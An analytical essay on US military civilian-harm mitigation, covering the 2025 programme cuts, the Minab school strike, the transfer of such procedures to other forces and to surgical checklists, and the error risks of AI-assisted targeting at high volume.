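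The programme had several faults before anyone proposed cutting it, including its timetable. The plan, published on 25 August 2022, required the department to finish the first 26 actions by the end of September and another 73 within the following year. About three-quarters of the work was thus due within 13 months, while the offices responsible were still recruiting. At least 14 organisations told the evaluators that they struggled to hire and train qualified people, partly because the Pentagon hires civilians slowly and had no established description of the skills it wanted.

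Under the plan, the new instruction was due to Austin for approval by September 2022, but it came out 15 months later. The Joint Staff had to wait for it before issuing its own more detailed instruction, which it did in July 2024. By February 2025, five of the ten commands that the evaluators examined had drafted their own procedures. Three could show that they had at least partly addressed the civilian environment in their operational plans.

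The steering committee of senior officials overseeing the work did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, with nine months of the plan left. Even then, some entries listed only "combatant commands". Many of those commands had carried out no recent strikes and had little experience to draw on. Without shared models, each had to develop much of its own guidance and training.

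The committee tracked progress through the organisations' own reports, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office told the evaluators that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff disputed the criticism, and its officers said they had checked the commands' reports against documents and that nobody had used the tracking tool the evaluators complained about. Policy officials refused to give the evaluators access to the tool or let them observe a committee meeting, so they could not check for themselves. The Joint Staff may be right about its own checks, but an outsider cannot confirm them on this evidence.

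The evaluators and the Joint Staff also disagreed about Action 5.e, which told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across doctrine. The Joint Staff did so, but the evaluators objected that doctrine is only advice, and that nobody had set the level of confidence an officer needs before declaring a target positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the action did not ask for that. Its reading is closer to the action's wording, but the evaluators' reading is closer to the purpose of the objective, which was to stop forces from attacking the wrong people. An organisation that works through 133 actions one at a time can complete an action without reducing the danger it was meant to address.

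The department had also never defined success. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement, and that officials in one organisation did not know what the plan was ultimately meant to achieve. The office recommended setting performance goals and measures, but the department rejected the recommendation. As a result, the department had many process measures, such as publications revised and posts filled, but no agreed outcome measure.

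### What the cuts of 2025 did

On Donald Trump's first day back in office in January 2025, officials already had orders to submit plans for closing the Center, according to *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* (Horton, Kelly and Lamothe, 2025). In February the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the head of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or abolish it, and the Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. By April 2026 Hegseth still had not announced a decision on any of this, but most of the programme was already gone. One command told the evaluators that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

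The table compares the programme before and after the cuts. The Center's staff numbers come from The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, and the rest comes from DoD OIG's findings.

| Part of the programme | By February 2025 | After the cuts began |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Met seven times in two years; slow to name who was responsible | Stopped meeting |
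| Shared database of incidents | Three of five test versions finished | Army stopped paying for it |
| Red-team school | Running since 2023 | Army stopped paying its instructors |
| Commands' own procedures | Five of ten had drafts | One issued its procedures in May 2025; some others held theirs back |
| Civilian Protection Center | Largely successful; 40 staff | Nine staff |

The programme would have missed its deadline even without the cuts. In February 2025 the evaluators already thought that ten actions might not be finished in time, and that four might not achieve what the plan intended. Users who tested the database found it unusable, and more money might not have fixed that quickly. The project was late and badly managed, but work was continuing. By July 2025 the evaluators had changed their rating of all 11 objectives to "at risk", because organisations had stopped working on them.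 The cuts also removed the parts that were going well. The evaluators had judged the Center largely successful, and by 2025 most commands had finally staffed the posts they had struggled to fill.

The Pentagon had not formally withdrawn Instruction 3000.17 by April 2026, so commands were still under orders to do work for which many no longer had the people or tools. The evaluators warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have, and asked for a plan to fix this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered in December 2025 that no plan was necessary. He wrote that the department had named a responsible official and that the Center still had full-time staff. The evaluators replied that the law also requires the official to ensure that the department follows the policy, and they left the recommendation open. Wes Bryant,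 who used to run the Center's work on assessing civilian harm, thinks the Pentagon kept a remnant of the Center mainly so that it could say it was obeying the law.

### The case against the programme

Hegseth, who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, has long complained that lawyers and officials impose rules that restrict soldiers too much (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Early in the war with Iran, he told reporters that American forces "don't waste time or lives", according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. He has also said that Iran places military equipment beside schools and hospitals.

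The argument behind these remarks, which he usually leaves incomplete, is that every check takes time, and a mobile missile launcher may fire or drive off before staff finish. If the enemy learns that Americans hesitate near schools, it has a reason to park its launchers there, which puts more children in danger. Rules also tend to grow stricter as they pass down the chain of command, as McChrystal's directive did. The Army's acting secretary raised another objection in February 2025, calling the programme redundant. Lawyers, intelligence officers and targeting staff already had to consider civilians, and the Joint Staff told the evaluators that the department had been complying with federal law on civilian harm anyway.

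Most of the programme's specialists gave commanders information but could not stop an attack. That weakens the complaint that the programme restricted commanders, although a red team will sometimes slow an operation by raising a doubt that somebody has to resolve. The argument that the programme duplicated existing work is harder to accept after Mosul and Kabul, where the existing lawyers, analysts and targeting staff had all been at work.

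Some lawyers also worry that generous policies may turn into binding law. Customary international law forms from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. If the United States and its allies routinely sent a second drone to look at a house, other governments or a court might one day argue that every state must do so. A government that fears this has a reason to keep good practices unwritten, or not to adopt them.

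The Pentagon's drafters tried to keep the new measures from becoming customary law. In a footnote to the action plan, they denied that the law of war or any other law required the measures. They also wrote in the instruction that it should not be cited as evidence of a duty under treaty or custom. Custom depends on states believing that they are legally bound, so these statements should carry considerable weight, but they cannot control what other states come to believe about their own obligations. In the published debate *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross described the plan and the instruction as a "unilateral effort" that civil society had pushed for. That description makes them look more like one country's policy choice than an emerging legal rule.

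### What the commanders wanted

In early 2025 Hegseth polled the leaders of the military's 11 major commands, apparently expecting them to agree with him. ProPublica obtained a memo with the results. The commanders could choose to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole programme.

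The poll had no option to keep the programme as it was, so the nine votes do not show that most commanders thought it too large. Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine. It warned that losing them would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification", and told Hegseth's staff that the work had made its forces more lethal.

Officers trying to persuade Hegseth had good reason to talk about lethality, and the memos, as reported, include no figures to support their claims about effectiveness. Commanders also rarely volunteer to lose staff. But these officers would have suffered the delays Hegseth was worried about, and none of them asked him to abolish the programme. By the start of the war with Iran in February 2026, he had cut it from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command had one person.

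### Yemen and Minab

Critics of the cuts point to two disasters that followed them. The first happened in Yemen in the spring of 2025, when two strikes caused nearly all of that year's 153 civilian deaths. The campaign also wounded 243 civilians by the Pentagon's count.

The published totals reveal little about the causes. Staff were already leaving some commands that spring, but it is unclear how many Central Command still had or whether any of them examined the two targets. It is also unclear whether anyone was mistaken about who was there. If planners misjudged how many people were present, a better map of civilian life might have helped. But if commanders expected heavy civilian losses and judged the target worth them, the same people would have died even if the specialists had done everything right.

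More is known about the second disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) relies on anonymous accounts from officials who took part in it. They described small failures that added up. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left staff little time to check each one. Intelligence about the site was out of date, and some staff trusted AI software to detect such problems.

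The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017, walls separated the two and each had its own entrance. Satellite pictures from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The note went into a different system from the targeting database, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, no civilian-harm team member looked at the site before the attack.

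In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack at Minab and in a strike the same day on Lamerd, where 22 people died. The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the war.

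The Minab strike closely resembles the kind of error the reforms were meant to prevent. The planners had the right location but were wrong about its use, and the reform plan called for every positive-identification policy to distinguish between the two. The plan also directed intelligence officials to add information about civilian sites to the targeting databases. A year before the strike, Central Command had predicted that fewer specialists would mean more misidentified targets. That prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, although a command defending its staff was likely to predict trouble in any case.

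But the wrong entry stayed in the database throughout the years when the programme had its staff. The database work was due by September 2023, and in February 2025 the evaluators still found that the commands' intelligence products lacked this kind of knowledge. Those staff might still have caught the error when the school appeared on a target list. If Central Command's 16 specialists had divided the first day's targets equally, each would have had more than 60 to check in whatever time the White House allowed. They would presumably have started with sites next to houses and schools, and a recent satellite picture of this one would have alerted them to the error. But they might instead have started with the hundreds of other targets and run out of time before reaching it.

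The cuts very probably removed a chance to save the children in Minab. The size of that chance depends on how the specialists would have chosen targets to examine and whether a commander under pressure would have listened to them, and the officials' accounts cover neither.

### Does restraint last only while it pays?

One explanation for this history is that armed forces protect civilians only as long as doing so helps their strategy. This fits Afghanistan fairly well, since McChrystal restricted airstrikes to win the war and the coalition later cut the staff who tracked casualties.

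The action plan fits less well. Austin ordered it five months after the last American troops left Afghanistan, when the United States was no longer trying to win over the population of an occupied country. The plan was also meant to apply to high-intensity war. It does say that protecting civilians helps to win wars, but by then the pressure came from a strike that had embarrassed the Pentagon internationally, a law that Congress had passed four years earlier, and years of campaigning by outside groups.

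The explanation fits the cuts even less well. No new war had shown that restraint was a losing strategy. The officers in charge of fighting said the programme helped them, but a civilian secretary with a different idea of war overruled them. One could save the explanation by basing it on whether the people at the top believe that restraint pays. That version is probably true, but it predicts very little, because one can learn what they believe only by watching what they do.

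The fate of each part of the programme depended largely on what it needed to keep going. The database and the red-team school needed new money from the Army every year, and the Army's leaders wanted to end the programme. The Center survived because Congress had required the department to run one, but the law didn't specify its size, and it kept fewer than a quarter of its staff. The eight revised manuals needed no staff to remain in print, but the measures that might have made a difference in Minab all required people at work on the day, for example to look at satellite pictures.

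Since the Minab strike, pressure from Congress and the commands has led the Pentagon to retreat partly from the cuts. In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a proposal for 70 full-time posts. It would let every regional command rebuild a team and would move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, where officials expect it to have more influence. Colby described this as keeping 35 per cent of the programme. That matches the mildest cut Hegseth offered his commanders in 2025, which nine of them accepted as the least bad choice. Hegseth then cut far more than that.

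Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not signed the proposal. The following month, allied officials met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, as part of a group the United States had helped to found. No American delegation attended, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

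## Do procedures still work when another organisation adopts them?

Other armed forces had been borrowing procedures on civilian harm from the Americans and NATO for more than a decade before Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme. Transfer means using a procedure in an organisation, or for a hazard, that it was not written for. It is easy to trace in documents, because officials cite one another's. Its effect on civilians is much harder to trace, and the best measurements of how well a safety procedure works after transfer come from surgery.

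### Shellfire in Mogadishu

The African Union sent troops to Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, in March 2007 to protect a weak transitional government from the insurgents of al-Shabaab. The mission, AMISOM, began with about 1,650 Ugandans and grew to nearly 18,000 people from six countries by mid-2013. *The African Union Mission in Somalia and Civilian Protection Challenges* (Williams, 2013) describes a typical exchange of fire in 2009 and 2010. Al-Shabaab fighters would fire a couple of mortar rounds from Bakara Market and leave. AMISOM would shoot back with heavy weapons, probably at points chosen in advance, without seeing where the shells fell, which soldiers call indirect fire. A Somali organisation estimated that 2,200 civilians died in the city in 2010, but nobody could say reliably how many AMISOM had killed.

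By then African Union officials could see that the shelling was turning residents against the mission, and they brought in advisers. These included a retired British general and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group that had worked with the coalition in Afghanistan. In spring 2011 AMISOM endorsed a new indirect-fire policy, summarised as "avoid, attribute, amend". Troops were to avoid indirect fire where they could, investigators were to find out who had caused any casualties, and the mission was to help people it had hurt. The advisers drew on *biri-ma-geydo*, a Somali tradition of sparing women, children and other innocents in war. Commanders tightened the chain of approval, restricted fire that nobody could observe, and set no-fire zones around sites such as schools and hospitals.

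AMISOM's mortar crews could follow these rules, but a force that could no longer shell a market blindly needed another way to stop enemy mortars firing from one. AMISOM asked for equipment to locate those mortars. The African Union told it to carry out the policy without extra money for training, drones or weapons-tracking equipment, and donors did not make up the shortfall. The policy became part of the mission's formal rules of engagement only in mid-2012. By then it was out of date, because it was written for a force without aircraft and Kenya had since joined the mission with aircraft.

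The African Union's general guidelines on protecting civilians also drew heavily on an unsuitable model, the guidelines the United Nations was writing for peacekeepers, who usually face much less fighting. Some UN missions protect civilians by sending out small patrols. In Mogadishu, the enemy was sometimes less than 50 metres away and could gather as many as 100 fighters through tunnels, so a small patrol was at serious risk.

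### The casualty tracking cell

CIVIC also proposed a cell to track civilian casualties, drawing partly on its work with the coalition in Afghanistan, which had its own cell. The UN Security Council endorsed the idea in February 2012. When a CIVIC team went to Mogadishu early that year to plan the cell, it met so much resistance that it left without doing its assessment.

The sources disagree about when the cell started. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis's *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* dates it to 2012. Just Security's *Before Leaving Somalia, African Union Should Provide Compensation for Civilian Harm*, written by a member of CIVIC's staff, says it began tracking casualties in June 2015. The cell more likely started real work in 2015, because the African Union said in October 2012 that it was still working towards one. If so, the mission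 ran its policy for four years without the unit meant to attribute the casualties.

The cell now has civilian, military and police staff. They combine the mission's own reports with information from hospitals, Somali officials, aid organisations, residents and the press, and brief commanders on the patterns they find. *The Civilian Casualty Tracking Analysis and Response Cell* (Rupesinghe, 2019) describes three obstacles to their work. Because AMISOM was divided into sectors, information did not flow between them. The mission had no fund for paying victims, so it could do little about the "amend" part of its policy. And the African Union, the donors and the countries that supplied the troops had all failed to make the cell a priority.

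The countries that supply troops matter most here, because a tracking cell at headquarters depends on their contingents to report their own mistakes. The African Union has limited means of making them report. Its 2023 policy on protecting civilians says only that regional organisations running missions should "encourage" contributing countries to investigate soldiers accused of violations.

Ukraine's army set up a tracking group in 2018 under simpler conditions, with one national chain of command. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis report that its analysts found certain mortars were causing a disproportionate number of civilian casualties, partly because officers could approve their use at a lower level of command. A national army can correct the approval rule with one order to all its units.

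### What happened to civilians in Somalia

In *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a compilation of military policies for the UN's humanitarian office, Bagshaw lists Somalia and Afghanistan among the places where limits on explosive weapons reduced harm. The evidence for Somalia is thin. Williams reports that accusations against AMISOM fell dramatically within a year of the mission hiring public relations contractors. Their agreement dates from February 2010, so much of the fall probably came before AMISOM's new policy. Better publicity can also reduce accusations even if the shelling continues. Al-Shabaab then withdrew from Mogadishu in August 2011, which ended the exchanges of fire across the market regardless of AMISOM's rules.

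The UN later attributed 178 civilian casualties to AMISOM over a year and a half in 2016 and 2017, about 4 per cent of the total, according to The Global Observatory's *Inadequate Strategies to Protect Somalis Undermine Efforts to Defeat al-Shabaab* (2018). That is a low figure for a force of some 22,000 at war, but the indirect-fire policy may have contributed little to it. The same article reports that AMISOM never fully implemented the policy, because it lacked equipment and training, and that accounts of indiscriminate shooting continued. There is also no comparable count from 2010, and by 2016 most of the mission was fighting outside the capital.

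The African Union rejected the UN's findings, but outsiders cannot compare them with the cell's data. Every Casualty Counts, which promotes the recording of deaths in war, notes that the cell did not publish information about the civilians AMISOM killed or injured. AMISOM had promised to be more open. ICRC's *Somalia, AMISOM's Indirect Fire Policy* quotes the mission's promise to acknowledge and apologise for incidents in which soldiers broke the rules.

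The cell has at least survived two changes of mission, passing to AMISOM's successor in 2022 and to the present mission in 2025. But in *With no viable collective plan emerging from the AU and Kampala summit*, Beshah and Dersso (2026) see a clear risk that the present mission will be unable to operate once the UN office supporting it closes in December.

### How the wording changes

A written policy can change in meaning when another organisation adopts it. African Union officials drew on the UN's policy when they wrote their own, and Tchie and McGowan (2025) found that the two organisations differ mainly in how they carry out protection, but also in how they define a civilian. The UN treats everyone as a civilian except people in certain categories, such as members of an armed group who have a "continuous combat function". The African Union excludes members of armed groups in general, without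 that qualification.

A man who cooks for al-Shabaab and never fights remains a civilian under the UN's wording, but may not under the African Union's. The African Union's policy does say that it doesn't alter the legal definition and that soldiers must treat doubtful cases as civilians. An officer comparing the two documents could easily mistake the missing words for a stylistic edit, but Tchie and McGowan point out that such differences affect whom troops regard as a legitimate target.

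### The Netherlands learns from Hawija

In June 2015 the Dutch air force bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, as part of the coalition against Islamic State. The strike set off a secondary explosion that killed at least 70 civilians and injured hundreds. The Dutch government did not reveal its responsibility until 2019. Less than two years after Hawija, explosives at the target also made the coalition strike in Mosul a disaster. The coalition's own staff could have learned from Hawija before then, but secrecy kept the Dutch parliament and outside experts from pressing anyone to do so.

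A commission of inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. It found that the Dutch had misjudged the target's surroundings, and that failures in intelligence and oversight were structural. The defence ministry had already begun to change. Since 2021 it has met regularly with academics and advocacy groups, through its Roadmap Process, to revise how it plans strikes, collects intelligence, works in coalitions and compensates victims.

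*Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025), a report for the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights in London, calls the Dutch process a compelling example of institutional learning. Karlshoej-Pedersen and Dorsey both take part in the process, so they know it well and have a stake in its reputation. For now, the Dutch have identified lessons and have a promising way of working on them, but according to the report the ministry is only beginning to implement many of the recommendations. The Netherlands also won't have outcome data soon, because a small air force would need many years of strikes before a lower rate of civilian deaths could be distinguished from chance.

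### Britain finds its own procedures have lapsed

Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues wrote mainly to persuade Britain to follow the Dutch and American examples before it had a disaster of its own. They found no public evidence that the Ministry of Defence could track the civilians it harmed, and no standing scheme to compensate them. The ministry finished its own study in the same month, November 2025, and has since released a summary. According to the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*, its findings largely match theirs. Britain has no central register of incidents or allegations, no formal system for tracking harm and no formal procedure for investigating it.

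The summary also describes how such procedures can disappear without anyone abolishing them. British forces once had ways to track casualties, investigate them and pay amends in Iraq and Afghanistan, but these fell into disuse after the campaigns ended, and Britain now has to rebuild its procedures. In 2012 the British government was funding a plan for a centre in Somalia that would have helped AMISOM estimate the danger to civilians before it fired, but AMISOM never built the centre.

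The ministry says that preventing civilian harm is "deeply embedded" in its culture, but a force without a register of incidents has no good way to check whether this is true. The summary recommends systems for tracking and investigating harm. It also recommends more tentative steps, such as a costed assessment and a group to "explore" what a formal programme would involve. The ministry does not intend to publish the full study.

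### A forum that outlived its American founder

The United States and the Netherlands founded the International Contact Group on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in 2023. Defence officials use this small, informal group to compare practices and hear briefings on casualties. Austria, Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway have attended. Jenny McAvoy, a former Pentagon official who helped design the American programme, told ProPublica that when the United States admitted its failures, other governments found it easier to admit theirs.

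The United States stopped taking part in 2025, and many people expected the group to collapse, but Britain and the Netherlands took over its leadership. The draft agenda for its 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters included coalition warfare and operations at sea. Andrew Hyde of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, suggests the change in leadership could protect the work from swings in American politics. However, one of the two countries now leading the group has no formal programme of its own, and nobody is obliged to follow the advice the group shares.

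Bagshaw reports that the European Union's military committee had already adopted lessons from Afghanistan in its 2016 concept for limiting collateral damage. NATO had its own policy on protecting civilians before the American action plan, and is now adding parts of the American approach. This evidence shows that the documents spread widely, but it does not include a count of civilians harmed before and after a country adopted them.

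### Measures for a bigger war

Most of these procedures grew out of counter-insurgency, while Britain and its allies are now preparing for war against large, well-equipped armies. The Pentagon asked CNA, an American research organisation, how it could protect civilians in such a war. The resulting study, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), draws on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades and describes four recurring failures. Someone often knew a fact that would have stopped the attack, but it did not reach the person firing. Forces knew too little about civilian life around the target. They assumed without evidence, for instance, that nobody was inside. They overlooked ways of attacking that would have put fewer people at risk.

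All of these failures can happen without an insurgent enemy. At Minab, for example, the analyst's note about changes at the site was in the wrong system. Measures against such failures should therefore still be useful in a large war, as long as staff can carry them out early or quickly. The table shows which practices depend on conditions that a large war would probably remove.

| Practice | Condition it relies on | Prospects in a large war |
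|---|---|---|
| Mapping civilian sites and listing places not to strike | Good information gathered beforehand | Useful if staff keep the maps current |
| Training against false assumptions | Time to rehearse before the war | Useful, though crews will be under more pressure |
| Watching a house for hours | Drones that can circle safely | Often impossible |
| Investigating every reported death | Few incidents and enough staff | Impossible for all incidents |
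| Visiting and compensating each family | Access to the site | Difficult in enemy territory |
| Revising rules after each incident | Time between incidents | Most learning has to happen in advance |

Lewis and colleagues recommend replacing the investigation of every incident with broader estimates of harm. Sampling is one way to do this. Suppose a force carries out 5,000 strikes in a month, and an analyst needs five days to review one properly. Reviewing them all would take 25,000 working days. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take 1,000 days, and if 20 of those strikes had harmed civilians, the force could estimate that about 10 per cent of all strikes had done so, give or take 4 percentage points. It could also compare weapons or types of target and change its rules during the war.

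But a force that samples would learn nothing about most of the families harmed. It can learn from its mistakes and still be unable to tell a particular survivor what happened or pay compensation. Lewis and colleagues accept that the response to harm in a large war would have to include help for whole communities, such as clearing unexploded bombs and rebuilding.

Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues want forces to do more of their learning before the fighting starts. Staff would use exercises to rehearse the dilemmas of a large war and test alternative tactics, because once the war begins they may not have months to correct a bad rule. The second-look rule from the bombed house would need such a rehearsal, because if no drone could return to the house, crews would have to know in advance whether to use a smaller weapon, wait, or attack on the old information.

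The forecasts deserve some caution because the cases come from the last two decades, when American forces mostly fought insurgents. The four failures may not be the most common ones in a large war, and an army that lost all its communications might experience a fifth. The studies are also less independent than they look, because Larry Lewis co-wrote the CNA study, the Ceasefire Centre's report and the UN disarmament institute's work on casualty data, as well as the American military's main studies of Afghanistan. His experience is hard to match, but agreement among these publications partly reflects one analyst's judgment.

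### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested far more thoroughly whether a procedure still works when other organisations adopt it. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that operating teams go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and what operation is due, check for allergies, make sure the patient has had any antibiotics needed, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the instruments and sponges at the end. Like a good military rule, the checklist sets out when to act, what to do, and a point at which anyone in the room can stop the work.

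Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tried the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Of the 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist, 1.5 per cent died, compared with 0.8 per cent of the 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. Serious complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and some governments made it compulsory.

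One of these was the Canadian province of Ontario, where David Urbach and colleagues compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one introduced a checklist. Their study, published in the same journal in 2014, covered 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. Complications hardly changed, and the adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data were compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise.

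### Three explanations for the gap

Part of the gap may come from the design of the 2009 study. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements during the year. Staff who knew that researchers were watching may also have taken more care. There were also few deaths, about 56 before the checklist and 32 after. A rough calculation from those figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 65 per cent for the fall in the odds of death. This calculation treats every patient as independent, but patients in one hospital share surgeons and equipment, so the real uncertainty is greater.

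The two studies conflict less than their headline results do, because a fall of a little under a fifth in the odds of death is just compatible with both. Even the small difference in Ontario would amount to roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months if the checklist caused it, but the data rule out a halving of deaths there. Urbach's study was also a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot show whether the checklist caused the difference.

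Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the most likely explanation was that Ontario's surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals told the government that they used it in nearly every operation. But a nurse can tick all 19 boxes while the surgeon is washing his hands, and the hospital will still count the checklist as used. Staff who are told to adopt a checklist by a deadline may never have the conversations it is meant to prompt.

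Later work in South Carolina gives this explanation some support. Haynes and colleagues offered hospitals there a long programme of training and local adaptation, and 14 completed it. In those hospitals the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 per cent in 2010 to 2.84 per cent in 2013, while in the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. However, the hospitals chose whether to take part, and those willing to complete such a long programme might have improved without it.

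Ontario's hospitals may also have had fewer problems for the checklist to fix. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent at the four hospitals in poorer settings and from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the four in richer ones, where the drop could have been chance. A reminder to give antibiotics on time and count sponges will not save many patients if the team already does both.

A trial in Norway suggests that better-off hospitals can still benefit from the checklist. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals started using it, which made an unrelated improvement a much less likely explanation for the result. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance. So local fit cannot be the whole explanation. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though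 less than the 2009 figures suggested, and a government order does not ensure proper use.

### Learning from other people's rockets

Hospitals were copying a finished rule. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the broader question of whether an organisation can learn from another's failure. In a 2010 paper in the *Academy of Management Journal*, they analysed orbital rocket launches since 1957. Organisations became less likely to fail as failures accumulated, both their own and those of other organisations. They learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

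This is encouraging, but rocket launches are unusually easy to learn from. Everyone can usually tell whether a satellite reached orbit, and a lost rocket is expensive enough to force an inquiry. Engineers elsewhere build similar engines, so they can learn from another organisation's broken valve. After an airstrike, the force responsible may not know that it has killed anyone, or may know and keep it secret, as the Dutch did for four years. Madsen and Desai also relied on records of past launches, in which technology improved as experience grew, and statistical adjustment can only partly separate their effects.

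### Conditions for transfer

A copied procedure has to address a failure that occurs in the adopting organisation. The peacekeeping guidance that the African Union borrowed did not fit street fighting, and the checklist may have helped Ontario's hospitals less than it helped poorer ones. An adopter can test the fit beforehand by checking whether the rule would have changed what people did in a few of its own past incidents.

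An organisation that adopts a procedure also needs the equipment and people that the original users relied on. For AMISOM's indirect-fire policy, that included a way to locate enemy mortars. A force preparing for a large war needs to find out which rules depend on a drone overhead and write alternatives for crews who won't have one. If the adopter cannot supply the equipment or people, it would do better to choose a simpler rule than to issue one that troops must break to defend themselves.

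Whoever issues a procedure must be able to get people to use it. AMISOM's headquarters had weak control over contingents from national armies. Ontario's government could compel hospitals to report but could not check what staff did in the operating room. Training and local leadership seem to help more than orders do. The hospital studies are the best evidence for this, but they are imperfect because the hospitals that trained most willingly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

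Local staff should be free to adapt the wording, as AMISOM's advisers did when they drew on a Somali tradition. They also need to know which words protect civilians, or they may drop a phrase like "continuous combat function" without noticing its effect. When conditions change, as they did in Somalia once Kenya brought aircraft, someone has to review the rule.

Organisations can learn from one another's failures only if they hear about them in enough detail to recognise the cause. The launch study supports this, and the Hawija case is consistent with it. A forum such as the contact group can help only if its members describe their failures as well as share their policies.

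An organisation can tell whether a new procedure has worked only if it counted harm before the procedure was introduced. The hospitals had such a baseline, so their researchers could debate a difference of 0.06 percentage points. Because AMISOM did not count harm beforehand, better records later cannot establish how many people its shells killed in 2010.

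## Do civilian-harm procedures still work when AI helps choose targets?

American officials wrote their civilian-harm procedures for staffs who found targets slowly enough to check them. AI decision-support systems now find many of the targets. These systems gather information about a battlefield and suggest what to attack, or how, but leave the decision to a person, unlike autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack a target on their own.

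### What the software does

The main American AI targeting system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could handle. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes an account of the system by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. In Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit to hit a given target and drafted plans of attack, including the munitions to use. Other systems suggest people to attack, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza.

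People still carry out several steps between an AI's suggestion and a strike. According to Defense One (2026), planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is ten times the number they could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

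### Positive identification in 14 minutes

Analysts need time to verify that a target is military. Suppose 20 analysts each spend 12 hours checking proposed targets. They have 144 minutes per target if there are 100 targets, but only about 14 if there are 1,000. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and that the analysts catch four-fifths of the errors at the slower pace but two-fifths at the faster one. They would approve one wrong target out of 100, but 30 out of 1,000. A tenfold increase in targets would therefore produce thirty times as many mistakes, even though the software was no less accurate and a person still approved every strike.

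The figures are invented, and the outcome could be different. A force that still attacked only 100 targets could use the hours the software saves to check each one again. The danger to civilians therefore depends heavily on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to attack more of them.

Accuracy standards can fail to account for this effect. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. A weapon with the same error rate as human operators would meet that condition, but if it attacked ten times as many targets, it would also hit ten times as many wrong ones.

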